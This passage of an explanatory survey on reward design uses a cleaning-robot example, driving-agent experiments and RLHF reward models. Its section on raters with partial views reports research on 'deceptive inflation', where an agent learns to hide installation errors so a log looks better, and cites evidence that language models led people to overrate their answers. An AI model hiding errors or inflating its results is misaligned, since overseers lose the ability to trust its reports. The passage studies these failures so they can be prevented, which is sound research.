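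The designer has to leave out of each reward any utility that will arise later, because the agent will be rewarded for that utility when it arises. If a robot got 10 for filling its bucket, because a full bucket usually leads to a clean floor, and another 10 for the clean floor, its reward would count the same benefit twice. The robot might well keep filling buckets instead of cleaning the floor.

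### The Icarus driving experiments

The simulated car from the earlier sections ran on Icarus, a programming language for agents that learn. *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents* (Shapiro, Langley and Shachter, 2001) describes an Icarus program as an approximately correct theory of how to behave, with some options left open. The agent learns from experience which options bring the most reward.

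The driving program was a list that the car ran through from the top at every step:

1. If a collision is imminent, brake.
2. If there is a slower car ahead, choose between cruising, slowing down, moving left and moving right.
3. If the car isn't at its target speed, speed up or slow down to reach it.
4. If a faster car is approaching from behind, choose one of several responses.
5. Otherwise, cruise.

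For each option, the car estimated the expected discounted reward from choosing that option now and following its learned policy afterwards. Each estimate was a weighted sum of the car's current observations, and the car adjusted the weights as it received rewards. Shapiro proved in his thesis that this learning method converges under a common set of Markov assumptions.

One experiment compared the two cars from the first section, which had the same reward. The "structured" car used this program, and the "flat" car could take any feasible action in any situation. The experimenters expected the structured car to learn faster but end up with less reward, because the program ruled out many policies, possibly including the best ones.

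The structured car was still ahead when the experiment ended, which surprised the researchers. They found a likely explanation only after drawing the learning curves, when they counted the combinations of situation and action for each car. The structured car had 24, and the flat car had more than 20,000. In 250,000 rounds of learning, the flat car could try each combination only about a dozen times on average, while the structured car could try each of its own more than 10,000 times.

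The "be all you can be" guarantee would have applied to both cars if their reward had been aligned with somebody's utility, but it doesn't limit how long an agent may take to reach its best performance. The flat car had every option the structured car had and many more, so in principle it could have driven at least as well. During those 250,000 rounds, though, a passenger would have been better off in the structured car.

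The goldfish driver was one of four cars in a second experiment, which Shapiro and Langley (2002) describe in *Separating Skills from Preference*. All four used the same driving program and differed only in their rewards. Shapiro and Gervasio summarise the results.

| Driver | Reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Penalty for departing from its target speed | Followed the car ahead closely |
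| Safe | Penalty for a short time to impact with the car ahead or behind | Kept the longest following distance and departed most from its target speed |
| Goldfish | Penalty for slowing down, speeding up and changing lanes | Kept the shortest following distance and cut in front of faster cars least often |
| Reckless | Reward for near misses, penalty for departing from its target speed | Sought out potential collisions |

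Some differences between the cars were side effects that no reward specified. The safe driver's reward didn't mention its target speed, yet it strayed further from that speed than any other car did, apparently because it readily changed speed to avoid potential collisions. The airport driver's reward didn't favor driving close to other cars, but Shapiro and Gervasio think that, like the goldfish driver, it got close to them because it resisted changing speed.

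The reward affected the car's behaviour only where the program left a choice, mostly when another car was in the way. On an open road, the program made the goldfish driver speed up to its target speed even though its reward penalised speeding up. The program also stopped the reckless driver from ramming the car in front, which its reward gave it no reason to avoid. Shapiro and Gervasio regard these limits as an advantage, because designers can try any reward without the car leaving the range of permitted behaviour. The limits also make the experiment weak evidence about what these rewards would do in a car without such a program.

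Hand-written rewards for driving tend to have faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, presents eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applies them to earlier work on cars that learn from rewards, and finds flaws in nearly all of it. A designer can easily write a faulty reward without noticing. For example, a designer might penalize a car 1 point for each second of delay and 50 points for a crash, which ends the trip. If something blocks the road permanently, and later penalties count as much as earlier ones, the car loses less reward by crashing into it than by waiting for more than 50 seconds. The Icarus program's first rule would have stopped the car regardless.

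The Icarus experiments tested whether rewards could control how the cars drove. They did not test Shapiro's claim about alignment with users, which rests on his proof. The experimenters, rather than real passengers, chose which features the four rewards would favour or penalise. They judged the results by how the cars drove and did not check whether the driving suited anyone.

Turning the goldfish driver's reward into an aligned one would take several more steps. Suppose a passenger with a real fishbowl assigns −200 to a spill, a lane change causes a spill one time in a hundred, and a speed change of two miles an hour causes one one time in a thousand. The reward should then subtract 2 for the lane change and 0.2 for the speed change. The passenger presumably also wants to arrive safely and on time, and the goldfish driver's reward had no terms for either. With those terms added, the car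 might slow down a little to avoid following too closely, despite the penalty for changing speed.

Shapiro and Gervasio planned a study that would have come closer to testing alignment. A passenger would ride in a simulated limousine and call out instructions such as "Slow down!" whenever they disagreed with its driving, and the car would learn from these corrections. The researchers would track how often the passenger corrected the car and use a questionnaire to ask how satisfied the passenger was. They predicted that corrections would become rarer, then level off once the car was driving as well as its program allowed. Some of the remaining corrections might come from a passenger who had noticed something on the road that the car could not sense.

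## Getting the user's numbers from questions and feedback

The cleaning robot's aligned reward combines the user's utilities, 10 for cleaning and −30 for a scratch, with the one-in-five chance that a hard scrub scratches the floor. Few users could state those utilities if asked, so the designer has to work them out by asking easier questions or by learning from the user's choices.

### Asking the user directly

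Shapiro and Gervasio propose a series of "simultaneous assessment experiments" to set the reward for each situation the agent perceives. For example, whenever the robot scrubs a floor hard and its dirt sensor then reads clean, the user inspects the same floor and assigns it a value. These values average 4 over many such floors, so the aligned reward for that case is 4.

This requires inspecting many floors. One value in five is −20 and the rest are 10, so even the average of 100 inspections is typically off by about 1.2. But the user doesn't have to do all the inspecting, because they can say once how bad a scratch is and somebody else can count how often hard scrubbing causes one.

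Decision analysts measure utilities by asking about gambles. In a standard-gamble question, the user chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. The analyst changes the odds until the user finds the two equally good.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the designer can set a dirty, unscratched floor to 0 and a clean, unscratched one to 10. The question might then be: "Your floor is dirty. Would you leave it as it is, or use a machine that always cleans the floor but scratches one floor in ten?" This user would use the machine. At one in two they would refuse, and at one in three they can't decide. If *u* is the utility of a clean floor with a scratch, then at that point

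0 = 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × *u*

so *u* is −20, and a scratch costs the user 30. This gives the familiar penalty of 6 for high pressure.

The user's answer doesn't have to be exact. If *q* is the risk at which the user can't decide, a scratch costs them 10/*q* and the penalty is 2/*q*. An answer of one in four would make the penalty 8, and one in two would make it 4. The robot scrubs gently with either answer, because it does so whenever the penalty is more than 3.

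Errors are more likely to change the robot's choice when the options are close. If hard scrubbing scratched only 8% of floors, the correct penalty would be 2.4 and the robot should scrub hard, for an expected utility of 6.6. If the user answered one in four, the penalty would rise to 3.2, the robot would scrub gently, and the user would lose 0.6 in expected utility per floor.

### How the number of questions grows

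A robot with ten yes-or-no features can perceive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations. At a minute each, valuing them all would take the user 17 hours. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the others are, the user only has to give ten amounts. Allowing every pair of features to have a joint effect adds 45 more. With five levels per feature instead of two, and no joint effects, there are almost ten million situations but only 40 amounts to give.

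The user's utility may not be additive, but the designer can check this for cleaning and scratches with one question. The user chooses between two coin tosses:

- Heads gives a clean floor without a scratch, and tails gives a dirty floor with one.
- Heads gives a clean floor with a scratch, and tails gives a dirty floor without one.

Both tosses give an even chance of a clean floor and an even chance of a scratch. A user whose utility adds the two attributes doesn't mind which toss they get, since both have an expected utility of −10. A user who minds scratches only on clean floors would prefer the first.

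Even if the user's utility is additive in the attributes, the reward may not be additive in the features, as with pressing hard with the rough pad. But the user doesn't have to value such combinations. For any combination of features *x*, the aligned reward is

10 × P(clean | *x*) − 30 × P(scratch | *x*)

The user supplies the 10 and the 30, and the designer measures the probabilities in trials. The number of questions for the user then depends on how many attributes they care about, so adding features to the robot means more trials but no more questions.

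### Learning from choices

Many people find it easier to choose between real options than to answer questions about gambles, and they often make such choices anyway while using a system. In the 1990s, Gervasio and two colleagues built INCA, an early system that learned from such choices. It was a scheduling assistant for emergencies involving hazardous materials.

Shapiro and Gervasio describe INCA, which shows the user several candidate schedules and has the user pick one to develop further. This repeats until the user accepts a schedule. INCA scores each schedule with a weighted sum of its attributes. It adjusts the weights based on the user's picks, using a version of the perceptron algorithm, a simple learning rule. Users can also give INCA directions, from a general "improve schedule" to the exact start time of a particular action. In experiments, INCA learned weights that reflected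 differences between users, and it learned faster from more detailed directions.

The basic perceptron rule adds the chosen plan's features to the weights and subtracts the rejected plan's. Suppose the cleaning robot starts with a weight of 10 on the chance of a clean floor and 0 on high pressure. It scores hard scrubbing at 9 and gentle scrubbing at 6, but the user picks gentle scrubbing. The weight on cleaning falls by 0.3 to 9.7, and the weight on pressure falls by 1 to −1. After three such corrections, the weights are 9.1 and −3. Gentle scrubbing now scores 5.46 and hard scrubbing 5.19, so the learning stops.

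The user's choice shows which plan they prefer but not by how much, so the robot now makes the right choice with the wrong weights. If the brush wears down until gentle scrubbing cleans only half the floors, the user still prefers gentle scrubbing, by 5 to 3. But the robot scores it at 4.55 and goes back to scrubbing hard, so the user has to correct it again.

Shapiro and Gervasio planned to use INCA's method in their study of a passenger correcting a simulated limousine. If the passenger said "Slow down" while the car was cruising, the car would raise its estimate of the value of slowing down in that situation, relative to cruising. These estimates include the rewards the car expects later as well as the immediate reward. Shapiro and Gervasio expected the car to learn faster this way than from numerical ratings. When a passenger names a better action, the car doesn't have to work out which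 of its past actions earned it a poor rating.

### What a reward model learns

Developers of language models also use people's choices, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each output to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that get high scores. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variant of it.

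The usual way to train a reward model assumes that people make mistakes, and that they make fewer of them when the difference is large. If outputs A and B are worth *G*(A) and *G*(B) to the rater, the rater picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*G*(A) − *G*(B))))

where β (beta) is a number that is higher for more consistent raters. With β = 1, a rater picks the better output 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. The reward model can therefore use how often people prefer one output to infer how much better it is, which the perceptron rule can't do.

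In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate an earlier result that enough comparisons reveal the value of every possible course of events, up to an added constant, if raters see everything that happened and choose by this formula. They acknowledge that real people don't follow the formula, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

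Their subject is what happens when raters don't see everything. Write *z* for what the rater sees and *B*(*y* | *z*) for how likely the rater then thinks each set of attributes *y* is. If the same events always look the same to the rater, the reward model learns

Σᵧ *B*(*y* | *z*) *U*(*y*)

again up to a constant. This is the rater's expected utility, given what they saw and believed. The aligned reward is Σᵧ P(*y* | *x*) *U*(*y*), which uses the reward's features *x* instead of the rater's view and the true probabilities instead of the rater's beliefs.

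Suppose the cleaning robot's rater judges floors from photographs that show dirt but not scratches, and believes that one floor in twenty has a scratch. The rater values a clean photograph at 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and a dirty one at −1.5. The expected reward is then 7.5 for hard scrubbing and 4.5 for gentle scrubbing, so the robot scrubs hard. It would scrub hard whatever the rater believed about scratches, because that belief lowers the value of every photograph by the same amount. If each photograph came with a record of the brush pressure, and the rater knew that hard scrubbing scratches one floor in five, the reward model would learn the aligned reward.

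### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that is truly best, and define two ways the first can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the first policy makes the rater overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, and also looks better to the rater. In overjustification, the first policy makes the rater underestimate its results less than the truly best policy would, but achieves less. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

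They prove that, if the same events always look the same to the rater, an agent that chooses the policy that looks best instead of the one that is best must make the rater overestimate more, or underestimate less, than the best policy would. A policy's apparent value is its real value plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The agent's policy looks at least as good as the best policy but achieves less, so its average overestimate must be higher, its average underestimate lower, or both.

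In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA in the normal way, which logs any error, or with a command that hides errors. Installing the drivers without trying CUDA is worth 1. If CUDA also installs, the total is 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hid the error.

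Suppose CUDA installs half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden an error. The rater therefore values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| Policy | What it achieves on average | What it seems to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Install only the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
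| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. It would log them if the rater were suspicious enough to put the chance of a hidden error above five in six.

But a suspicious rater can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, and a rater who sees only the drivers in the log is 90% sure the agent hid an error. Stopping after the drivers is the best policy and achieves 1, but to the rater it seems to achieve −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging any error achieves −2.5, both in fact and in the rater's estimate. The agent therefore tries an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a log that doesn't mention CUDA.

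Lang and colleagues got the same results when they simulated this example, but their rater was a program that followed the formula, so the simulation doesn't show how people behave. Lang and Forré cite some evidence about people. In a 2017 experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from video, and some approved when the hand was only in front of a ball because they thought it was grasping the ball. In a 2024 study, language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and computer programs.

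### Correcting for what the rater believed

A designer who knows what the rater believed can reinterpret the feedback. For example, a rater who approves of the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball shows that they value grasping.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction on four test cases in which ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the case in the table above, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by the rater. A reward can fit that feedback perfectly while putting an enormous value on success with the error-hiding command.

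Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that raters have a probability in mind for every possible course of events. In their model, a rater believes that certain features are present to certain degrees, and the rating is a weighted sum of those degrees. The true value uses the same weights but the degrees to which the features are actually present. A designer who knows the rater's beliefs can work out the weights from the ratings and apply them to the true features.

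In one example, a rater cares about four features of computer code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater judges four pieces of code. Only one has a vulnerability, and the rater misses it, so none of the ratings depends on the weight for vulnerabilities. A reward that favours vulnerabilities therefore fits the ratings as well as the correct one does.

The designer can solve the problem with a fifth piece of code that looks the same to the rater as the one with the missed vulnerability, except that the rater notices a vulnerability in it. The difference between the two ratings is the weight on vulnerabilities. The designer can then subtract the right amount for the missed vulnerability, even though the rater still doesn't notice it.

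This would also help the rater who judges floors from photographs. A few photographs with visible scratches would reveal that a scratch lowers the user's utility by 30. The designer could then apply that penalty to hard scrubbing, weighted by the measured one-in-five chance of a scratch.

The correction requires knowing both what happened and what the rater thought happened. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a very capable AI model could supply both, perhaps with a prompt to consider the input as a typical human evaluator would. They call the simulation of the rater's beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it.

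### When the rater sees what the agent can't

In the photograph example, the rater lacked information, but the robot's features were good enough because it records its own brush pressure. The opposite can also happen. Suppose the rater inspects each floor under a bright light and sees every scratch, while the reward model's only inputs are the dirt reading and the pressure.

The rater compares two clean floors, one scrubbed gently and one scrubbed hard. In four out of five comparisons, neither floor has a scratch, and the rater picks at random. In the remaining fifth, the hard-scrubbed floor has a scratch, and the rater almost certainly rejects it. The rater therefore picks the hard-scrubbed floor 40% of the time. Under the formula with β = 1, the reward model learns from this rate a penalty of only 0.4 for high pressure instead of 6, so the robot scrubs hard.

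The rater's judgements are correct, but the reward model doesn't capture how bad the damage is. A scratched floor loses the comparison almost every time, and would still lose if a scratch lowered the user's utility by 15 instead of 30. The designer can avoid this by including scratches in the reward model's inputs during training, then averaging over them using the measured scratch rates.

The comparisons also have to be close enough to show how much a scratch lowers the rater's utility. For example, the rater could compare three dirty floors with three clean ones, one of which has a scratch. This rater would pick each about half the time, so one scratch lowers their utility by as much as cleaning three floors raises it. This comparison is nearly the same question as the standard gamble.

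An agent that can't detect scratches needs a surrogate feature, such as pressure, but a rater who can't detect them needs either a better view of the floor or knowledge of both the pressure and the true scratch rate. Without either, the designer has to know what the rater believed, and the rater has to notice at least some scratches. Adding pressure to the reward model's inputs doesn't help if the rater sees only photographs, because the rater will give two equally clean floors the same rating whatever the pressure was.

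### A user who misunderstands the robot

Some users write the reward themselves and may choose a bad one because they misunderstand what the robot can do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from the user's expectations about which states the robot will reach or avoid. The user picks a reward they think will make the robot meet these expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the robot in the real world violates an expectation.

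For example, a user who thinks that scrubbing never causes scratches might expect clean, scratch-free floors and reward the robot only for clean floors. This reward would work if the user were right, but in reality it makes the robot scrub hard and scratch some floors, so it is misspecified. Expectations also contain less information than utilities, because an expectation of no scratches rules out a one-in-a-thousand risk of scratches just as it rules out a one-in-five risk.

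Mechergui and Sreedharan infer the user's expectations from the reward the user chose. They assume that the robot knows how the user imagines its world, and that the user can work out which policies would be optimal in that imagined world. If any of those policies visits a state, the user can't have meant to forbid it, or they would have chosen another reward. Similarly, if the user wants the robot to reach a state, all of those policies must visit it.

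This method gives the robot a list of states that might be forbidden and a list of states that might be goals. The robot looks for a policy that, in the real world, avoids every state on the first list and reaches every state on the second. If it can't find one, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, for example whether it has to avoid one of them, and then tries again.

They tested this on five kinds of grid world, including a maze and a set of connected rooms. The simulated user had false beliefs about things like where the obstacles were. The method needed between 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. An older method that also asks questions couldn't solve any of the problems in half an hour.

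They also tried a simplified version of inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the user really wants. It violated between one and six expectations on average. The new method violated none, but it had the advantage of asking questions. The answers came from a record of the correct ones, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people, who might answer wrongly.

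Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a case in which no reward can satisfy the user. A robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has confused them. Any reward that looks right to the user therefore makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that looking for a single true reward makes no sense here, and that the robot should try to meet the user's expectations instead.

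The case depends on how the model defines the reward, which is a function of the robot's current state and action. The robot can't act after it reaches either end state, so it can earn a reward only for pressing a particular switch. If the reward could depend on where the robot ends up, a reward of 10 for the safe state would both look right to the user and make the robot press the right switch.

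## Numerical changes that preserve or alter the best course of action

A designer who has an aligned reward may still want to change its numbers, for example by doubling them all, subtracting some amount at every step to make the robot work faster, or capping the largest ones. Some of these changes don't affect the robot's choices, while others reverse them. The difference often appears only over a series of decisions, so the designer first needs a reward that is aligned over the whole series.

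### Rewarding expected utility given the history

The robot can't see scratches, so it must base its decisions on its history. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a standard way to handle hidden states by treating the history itself as the state. The chance of each next history depends only on the present history and the action, so histories form an ordinary Markov decision process. The reward for an action is then its expected one-step reward over the hidden states, given the history.

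The same construction works for a user's utility. Write *h* for the history before step *t*, *a* for the action and *u* for the utility the user gets from that step. The reward is

*R*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u* | *h*, *a*]

For any policy that chooses actions from the history, the expected reward at step *t* is the average of E[*u* | *h*, *a*] over the histories and actions the policy might produce. Averaging a conditional expectation gives the unconditional expectation, so this average equals the user's expected utility from step *t*. As with the earlier per-step rewards, the discounted sum over steps is the user's expected total utility, so the reward ranks all policies as the user would.

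This works whatever policy the robot learns, because a full history always satisfies structural alignment.

Some users don't value each step separately. A tenant might lose a deposit worth 30 if the flat has any scratches, however many. The blog post *Utility versus Reward function* shows that if the number of steps is fixed, a designer can turn any utility over complete outcomes into a reward over histories. The designer picks a reference policy and rewards each step with the resulting change in the user's expected utility, assuming the agent follows the reference policy from then on. These changes add up to the final expected utility minus its starting value, which the agent can't affect.

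For the deposit, the reference policy could be gentle scrubbing, which never scratches. Each hard scrub gains 3 in cleaning, but the first raises the chance of losing the deposit from 0 to 0.2, an expected cost of 6. The second raises it to 0.36 and costs 4.8, and the third costs 3.84. A robot that considered only the next room would never start scrubbing hard. But in a ten-room flat, scrubbing every room hard gains 30 in cleaning and costs 26.8 in expected deposit, so it is better for the tenant than scrubbing every room gently.

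The construction can fail when the task never ends. In the post's counterexample, utility is 1 if the agent chooses one action forever and 0 if it ever chooses another. If the reference policy always chooses the other action, the expected utility is 0 after every finite history, so every reward is 0, even though always choosing the first action would achieve a utility of 1. A discounted sum of bounded utilities doesn't have this problem, because the distant future contributes almost nothing to the sum.

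### A floor that scratches on the second hard scrub

Full histories soon become too long to use, so designers give the agent a summary instead. If the summary leaves out important information, the agent may be unable to behave well.

Suppose the floor has a coat of wax. The first hard scrub strips the wax and does no harm, but the second always scratches the floor. The robot cleans this floor once in the morning and once in the evening. As before, a gentle scrub is worth 6, a hard one is worth 9, and a scratch subtracts 30.

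| Morning | Evening | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Gentle | 12 |
| Hard | Gentle | 15 |
| Gentle | Hard | 15 |
| Hard | Hard | −12 |

A reward that depends only on the dirt reading and the current pressure can't get the robot to do what the user wants. If the penalty for high pressure is less than 3, the robot scrubs hard in both the morning and the evening, and if it is more than 3, the robot scrubs gently both times. Structural alignment fails here because the chance that a hard scrub in the evening leaves a scratch depends on what the robot did in the morning.

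Adding a counter fixes this. The counter records how many times the robot has scrubbed the floor hard since the last waxing, and the reward subtracts nothing for a hard scrub when the count is zero and 30 when it is one. The robot then scrubs hard once and gently once.

The robot must also be able to read the counter when it chooses an action. If the reward depends on the count but the robot can't read it, the robot knows that some hard scrubs greatly reduce its reward but not which ones. Treating both visits alike, it can get 12 by always scrubbing gently, or 12.3 by scrubbing hard at random one time in ten. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, note that random policies can outperform deterministic ones for agents with limited memory. Policies that change over time can also outperform fixed ones. For example, a robot with a clock but no counter could get 15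 by scrubbing hard every morning and gently every evening, provided the user waxed the floor every night.

Sinha and Mahajan also give two conditions under which a summary is as good as the full history:

- The summary and the action determine the expected reward as well as the full history and the action do.
- The summary and the action predict the next summary as well as the full history and the action do.

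The counter meets both conditions, but a list of the last three scrubs doesn't, although keeping a short window of recent observations is a common technique. After one hard scrub and three gentle ones, the list no longer contains the hard scrub, so the robot may scratch the floor.

The agent could instead track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history. A belief state always meets the two conditions, but the agent can compute it only if it knows how the world works. A robot that is still learning about floors by trial and error doesn't know the chance that a scrub strips the wax.

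A designer who learns the reward from the user's ratings has to separate a state's immediate value from what the user expects to happen later. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), common methods of reward learning tend to give a high reward to states from which people expect good things later, even if those states have no immediate value. They could likewise give too low a reward to a floor stripped of its wax, which a user might rate 5 lower because it is now easy to scratch. If the learned reward subtracts 5 when the wax comes off, one hard scrub and one gentle one earn the robot 10, while two gentle ones earn 12. The robot therefore leaves the wax on, and the user loses 3.

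### Scaling the reward and adding constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best course of action. If all its rewards are doubled, the original robot expects 12 from gentle scrubbing and 6 from hard scrubbing, instead of 6 and 3, so gentle scrubbing is still better. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that positive scaling never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the probabilities in the environment are.

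The designer has to scale every part of the reward by the same factor. Tripling the 10 for a clean floor while leaving the penalty for high pressure at 6 raises the reward for gentle scrubbing to 18 and for hard scrubbing to 21, so the robot scrubs hard.

Scaling can also change the behaviour of an agent that doesn't always choose the best action. Suppose the robot chooses at random but favours better actions, using the formula for human raters in the previous section with β = 1. It scrubs gently 95% of the time with the original reward, but only 57% if the designer divides every reward by ten. Scaling can also affect language models, because their developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the model moves too far from its earlier behaviour. Doubling the reward without doubling this penalty has the same effect as halving the penalty.

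Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best choice in a single decision, since it shifts every option equally. It also does not change the best policy over a fixed number of steps, because every policy collects the constant the same number of times. But if the agent's actions affect when the task ends, the constant can change which policy is best, because it adds to or subtracts from the total reward at each extra step.

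For example, suppose the robot works on one dirty floor until its sensor reads clean, then stops and earns nothing more. It can scrub gently, scrub hard or wave its brush in the air, which achieves nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the expected total reward for repeating each action until the floor is clean.

| Constant added to each step | Scrub gently | Scrub hard | Wave the brush |
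|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0 |
| +2 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 20 |
| −15 | −14.1 | −13.2 | −150 |

A bonus of 2 per step makes the robot wave its brush forever, because cleaning the floor would end the bonuses. A penalty of 15 per step makes it scrub hard, because finishing sooner means fewer penalties. Either change makes a previously aligned reward misaligned, even if the designer meant the bonus to encourage the robot and the penalty to hurry it.

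*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves a more general rule for tasks that never end. The ranking of policies stays the same if the change turns every expected total *G* into *cG* + *d*, where *c* is positive and neither number varies between policies. In the table, *d* does vary, because the bonus adds about 3.1 to gentle scrubbing, 2.2 to hard scrubbing and 20 to waving the brush.

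The designer can repair the reward by continuing to pay the bonus after the robot stops, or by paying its discounted value in one sum. The future bonuses are worth 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + …, which comes to 18. If the robot gets an extra 18 when it finishes the floor, every policy's total goes up by exactly 20, and gentle scrubbing is best again. (This is a special case of potential-based shaping, a larger family of safe changes.)

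### Changes that keep the order but not the distances

A designer might also shrink large rewards more than small ones while keeping them in the same order. If each option leads to a guaranteed reward and the agent chooses only once, this doesn't change the best choice, because the same option still has the highest reward.

When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the differences between rewards affect which action is best. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected reward of 5, so it beats a sure 4. If the designer replaces each reward with its square root, the gamble has an expected reward of about 1.6 and the sure option has 2, so the agent picks the sure option.

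Changing rewards in a way that preserves their order can alter the best plan even without uncertainty, if the agent adds up rewards over several steps. A plan that earns 9 and then 0 beats one that earns 4 and then 4. If each reward is replaced by its square root, the first plan earns 3 in total and the second earns 4. Taking the square root of each plan's total instead would have kept the first plan ahead.

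Capping the rewards reverses the cleaning robot's decision. If the designer limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a clean floor earns 1 after either kind of scrubbing, because the original rewards of 10 and 4 both exceed the cap. A dirty floor earns 0 after a gentle scrub and −1 after a hard one. The expected reward is now 0.6 for gentle scrubbing and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for hard scrubbing, so the robot scrubs hard.

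If designers obtained the user's utilities from choices between gambles, those utilities already include the user's attitude to risk. Shrinking the large rewards because the user dislikes risk would account for that dislike twice and make the robot more cautious than the user.

### The classes of changes in Skalse et al.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sort changes to a reward into classes and work out what each class preserves. They assume that the agent can observe the full state and that there are finitely many states. For a robot that can't see scratches, a summary such as the counter could play the part of the state. Besides potential-based shaping, they define these classes:

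| Class | What the designer may do | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Positive linear scaling | Multiply every reward by one positive number | Double everything |
| Zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Change rewards in any way that keeps their order and keeps zero at zero | Take the cube root of each reward |
| S′-redistribution | Move reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average | Give 3 for every hard scrub, instead of 4 if the floor is clean and −6 if it is dirty |
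| Masking | Change the reward freely for a chosen set of transitions | Change the reward for using a rough pad the robot doesn't have |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | Make any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | Lower the expected reward of a hard scrub from 3 to 1 |

The right class of transformations depends on how the designer will use the reward. If the agent always finds a best policy, the designer can use any optimality-preserving transformation, but no other change. Learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, however, so Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. For example, a reward might give 6 to gentle scrubbing, −3 to hard scrubbing and 3 to the rough pad, while the user's expected utilities are 6, 3 and −3. The best action is the same, but if the gentle setting breaks, the robot will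 use the rough pad, which is the worst option for the user.

Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states this result, and the proof comes from an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

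This answer holds only while the environment stays the same. S′-redistribution preserves an action's average reward, which depends on how likely each result is. The aligned reward for a gentle scrub is 10 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is dirty, which averages 6. A reward of 0 for a clean floor and 15 for a dirty one also averages 6, so the robot behaves just as well with it. Once the brush wears down and gentle scrubbing cleans only one floor in five, the average of this second reward rises to 12. The robot keeps scrubbing gently, although the user would now get an average of 2 from gentle scrubbing and 3 from hard scrubbing.

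Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a redistributed reward can give the actions any expected values. A learned reward that produces good behaviour in a simulator may therefore fail to do so in a real house.

A complete and correct ranking of outcomes isn't enough to choose well under uncertainty. The cleaning robot's user assigns a utility of 10 to clean, 0 to dirty, −20 to clean with a scratch and −30 to dirty with a scratch. If a scratch lowered utility by only 11 instead of 30, the utilities would be 10, 0, −1 and −11, and the ranking would be the same. But hard scrubbing would then have an expected utility of 9 − 2.2 = 6.8 and would be the better choice.

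A rater who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't, because under the formula in the previous section the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two outcomes are in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on having unlimited data.

Choices between gambles reveal more than rankings of outcomes do. If the user ranks every gamble over complete courses of events, that ranking determines the reward except for positive scaling, a limited form of potential-based shaping, and the values of transitions that can never occur. This rules out S′-redistribution. For example, a reward of 3 for every hard scrub would imply that the user doesn't care whether it cleans the floor.

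### Bending the harmlessness score in language-model training

Some designers deliberately apply a nonlinear change to alter behaviour they think is wrong. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026; first appeared in 2025) did this with language models in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. Developers often train separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and add or average their scores. A very helpful but dangerous answer can then get the same combined score as a moderately helpful, safe one.

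Their remedy comes from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how utility depends on consumption. More bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less utility than the last. The first crumbs are extremely valuable to someone who has no bread, and an extra loaf is almost worthless to someone who has plenty. By analogy, the reward should respond strongly when an answer is unacceptably harmful and weakly when it is already safe enough.

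They transform the harmlessness score *r* before adding it to the helpfulness score. With the settings they chose, the transformed score is

- ln(1 + *r*) if *r* is above 0
- 2*r* if *r* is 0 or below

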